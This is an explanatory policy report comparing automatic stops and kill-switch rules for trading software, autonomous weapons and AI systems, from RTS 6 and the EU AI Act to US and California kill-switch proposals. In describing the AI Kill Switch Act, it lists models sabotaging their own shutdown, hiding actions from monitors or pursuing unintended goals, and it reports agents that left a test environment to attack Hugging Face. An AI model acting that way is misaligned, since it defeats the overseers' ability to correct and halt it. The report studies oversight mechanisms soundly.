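It is easier to have a program report its stops than to take away its authority to make them. The program can announce a stop as it acts, without adding to *D*, *R* or *X*, and can let a person override it. At Knight, software could have blocked new orders at the limit and told the trading desk what it had blocked and why, leaving a named person to decide on the restart. This would meet most of the concerns on all three sides. They would still disagree about stops that are both urgent and far-reaching, such as shutting down a model that hospitals use, because either waiting or a false trigger may be disastrous.

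### Rules that require machines to act

Financial regulators already require some automatic stops. The EU's 2017 technical rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require firms to check every order against limits on price, size and the number of messages. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must also be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

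RTS 6 separately requires a kill function that lets a firm "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all" of its unexecuted orders. A person may operate it, and monitoring software must alert staff within five seconds of a problem. The kill function doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would still have held whatever it had already bought.

In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent mistaken orders "by rejecting orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters". The controls must also block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The rule doesn't require kill switches by name, although exchanges and brokers offer them. It was already in force when Knight's software failed, but it gave no protection because the firm had left its limit unconnected. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating the rule.

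The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, but a weapon that can't stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive also exempts some supervised defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. These defences protect crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, which leave little time to respond.

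All these rules deal with machines whose limits an engineer can write down in advance, such as a price, a position or an area. So does UN Regulation 157, which requires a car to stop by itself if its driver doesn't respond.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on stopping a system focus on the person overseeing it. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

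Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must inform the system's maker and the authorities and "suspend the use of that system". Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have.

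Neither article requires an automatic trigger. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a stop button would suit the drifting lending model because the bank has weeks to press it. If the harm takes nine seconds, a person could be too slow to prevent it even with a working stop button. Article 14 does require oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that a fast system needs more than a button.

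These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. They also point out that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk under the Act. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside these two articles. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

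### Kill switches in the US Congress

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company running them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

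Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident could be a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its makers and operators didn't intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Some of these can happen before anyone gets hurt, so the Secretary can order a response before a disaster occurs.

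The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't require an automatic trigger.

A government order is also slow compared with a trading limit. Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so its report could have arrived as late as 4 August, three weeks after Hugging Face stopped the attack. The government can move faster if it already knows of a danger. In June, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its public model. Even 90 minutes is far too long for an error like Knight's.

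The July attack might not have counted, because the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that its hacking test qualified.

Republican senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US. The bill would let companies decide whether to use the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, but Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the request. Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could cover ordinary software, such as programs that analyse drug prescriptions. He proposed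 that a committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The article describes the bill's aim as keeping humans in control but mentions neither an automatic trigger nor a decision-maker. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents.

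None of these bills had become law by early October, when Perez wrote that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, from June, doesn't create one either, and its section on frontier models bars reading it as authority for mandatory approval before release. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

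### California's order and what followed

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Some headlines linked the order to a kill switch, but CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that it doesn't require companies to install one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly.

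The recommendations go much further than the order. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down a model in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

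UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the conditions for an emergency order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

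The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 26 November) reported that Newsom's administration had drafted the legislation and that Newsom wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office.

| Rule or proposal | Requires a capacity to stop? | Requires an automatic trigger? | Who decides? | Status |
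|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules (RTS 6) | Yes | Yes, at preset limits | The firm; designated staff re-enable the system | In force |
| US market access rule | It must block orders; no kill switch by name | Yes, at preset limits | The broker sets the limits | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, the weapon must stop or ask | Commanders and operators | Revised in 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | No | The deployer, through people it assigns | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
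| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | None reported | The company | Fast-track request blocked in September 2026 |
| California's executive order | No, it asked for proposals | No | Nobody | Signed in September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | Yes | None reported | State officials, if the company doesn't act | Legislation drafted by late November 2026 |

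### What the rules leave open

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The survey includes private companies' own policies and documents with other purposes, so the other 33 were not necessarily meant to set such requirements. More significantly, none of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again.

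Perez notes that the AI Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence should support it, or on what conditions the system may resume. Korea's law on intelligent information services provides for an emergency shutdown, but only at an agency's request.

The newer American proposals fill some of the gaps. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order must preserve the model and its activity data, warn users, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the Secretary must then verify. The bill sets no condition for lifting the order other than a successful appeal, but California's recommendations do. Neither proposal is as concrete as the EU trading rule under which a designated staff member re-enables the system.

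Coordination is the hardest part of stopping AI agents, because ordering one company to stop an agent doesn't stop the jobs the agent has left running at other companies. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop mechanism at every site where someone can halt an agent, and emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, such as cloud services. He also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

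In a Kiteworks survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks is a software company that sells security products, so it benefits from such a result. The AI Kill Switch Act would change little for most of these organisations, because its duties apply only to companies that offer a very large model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.
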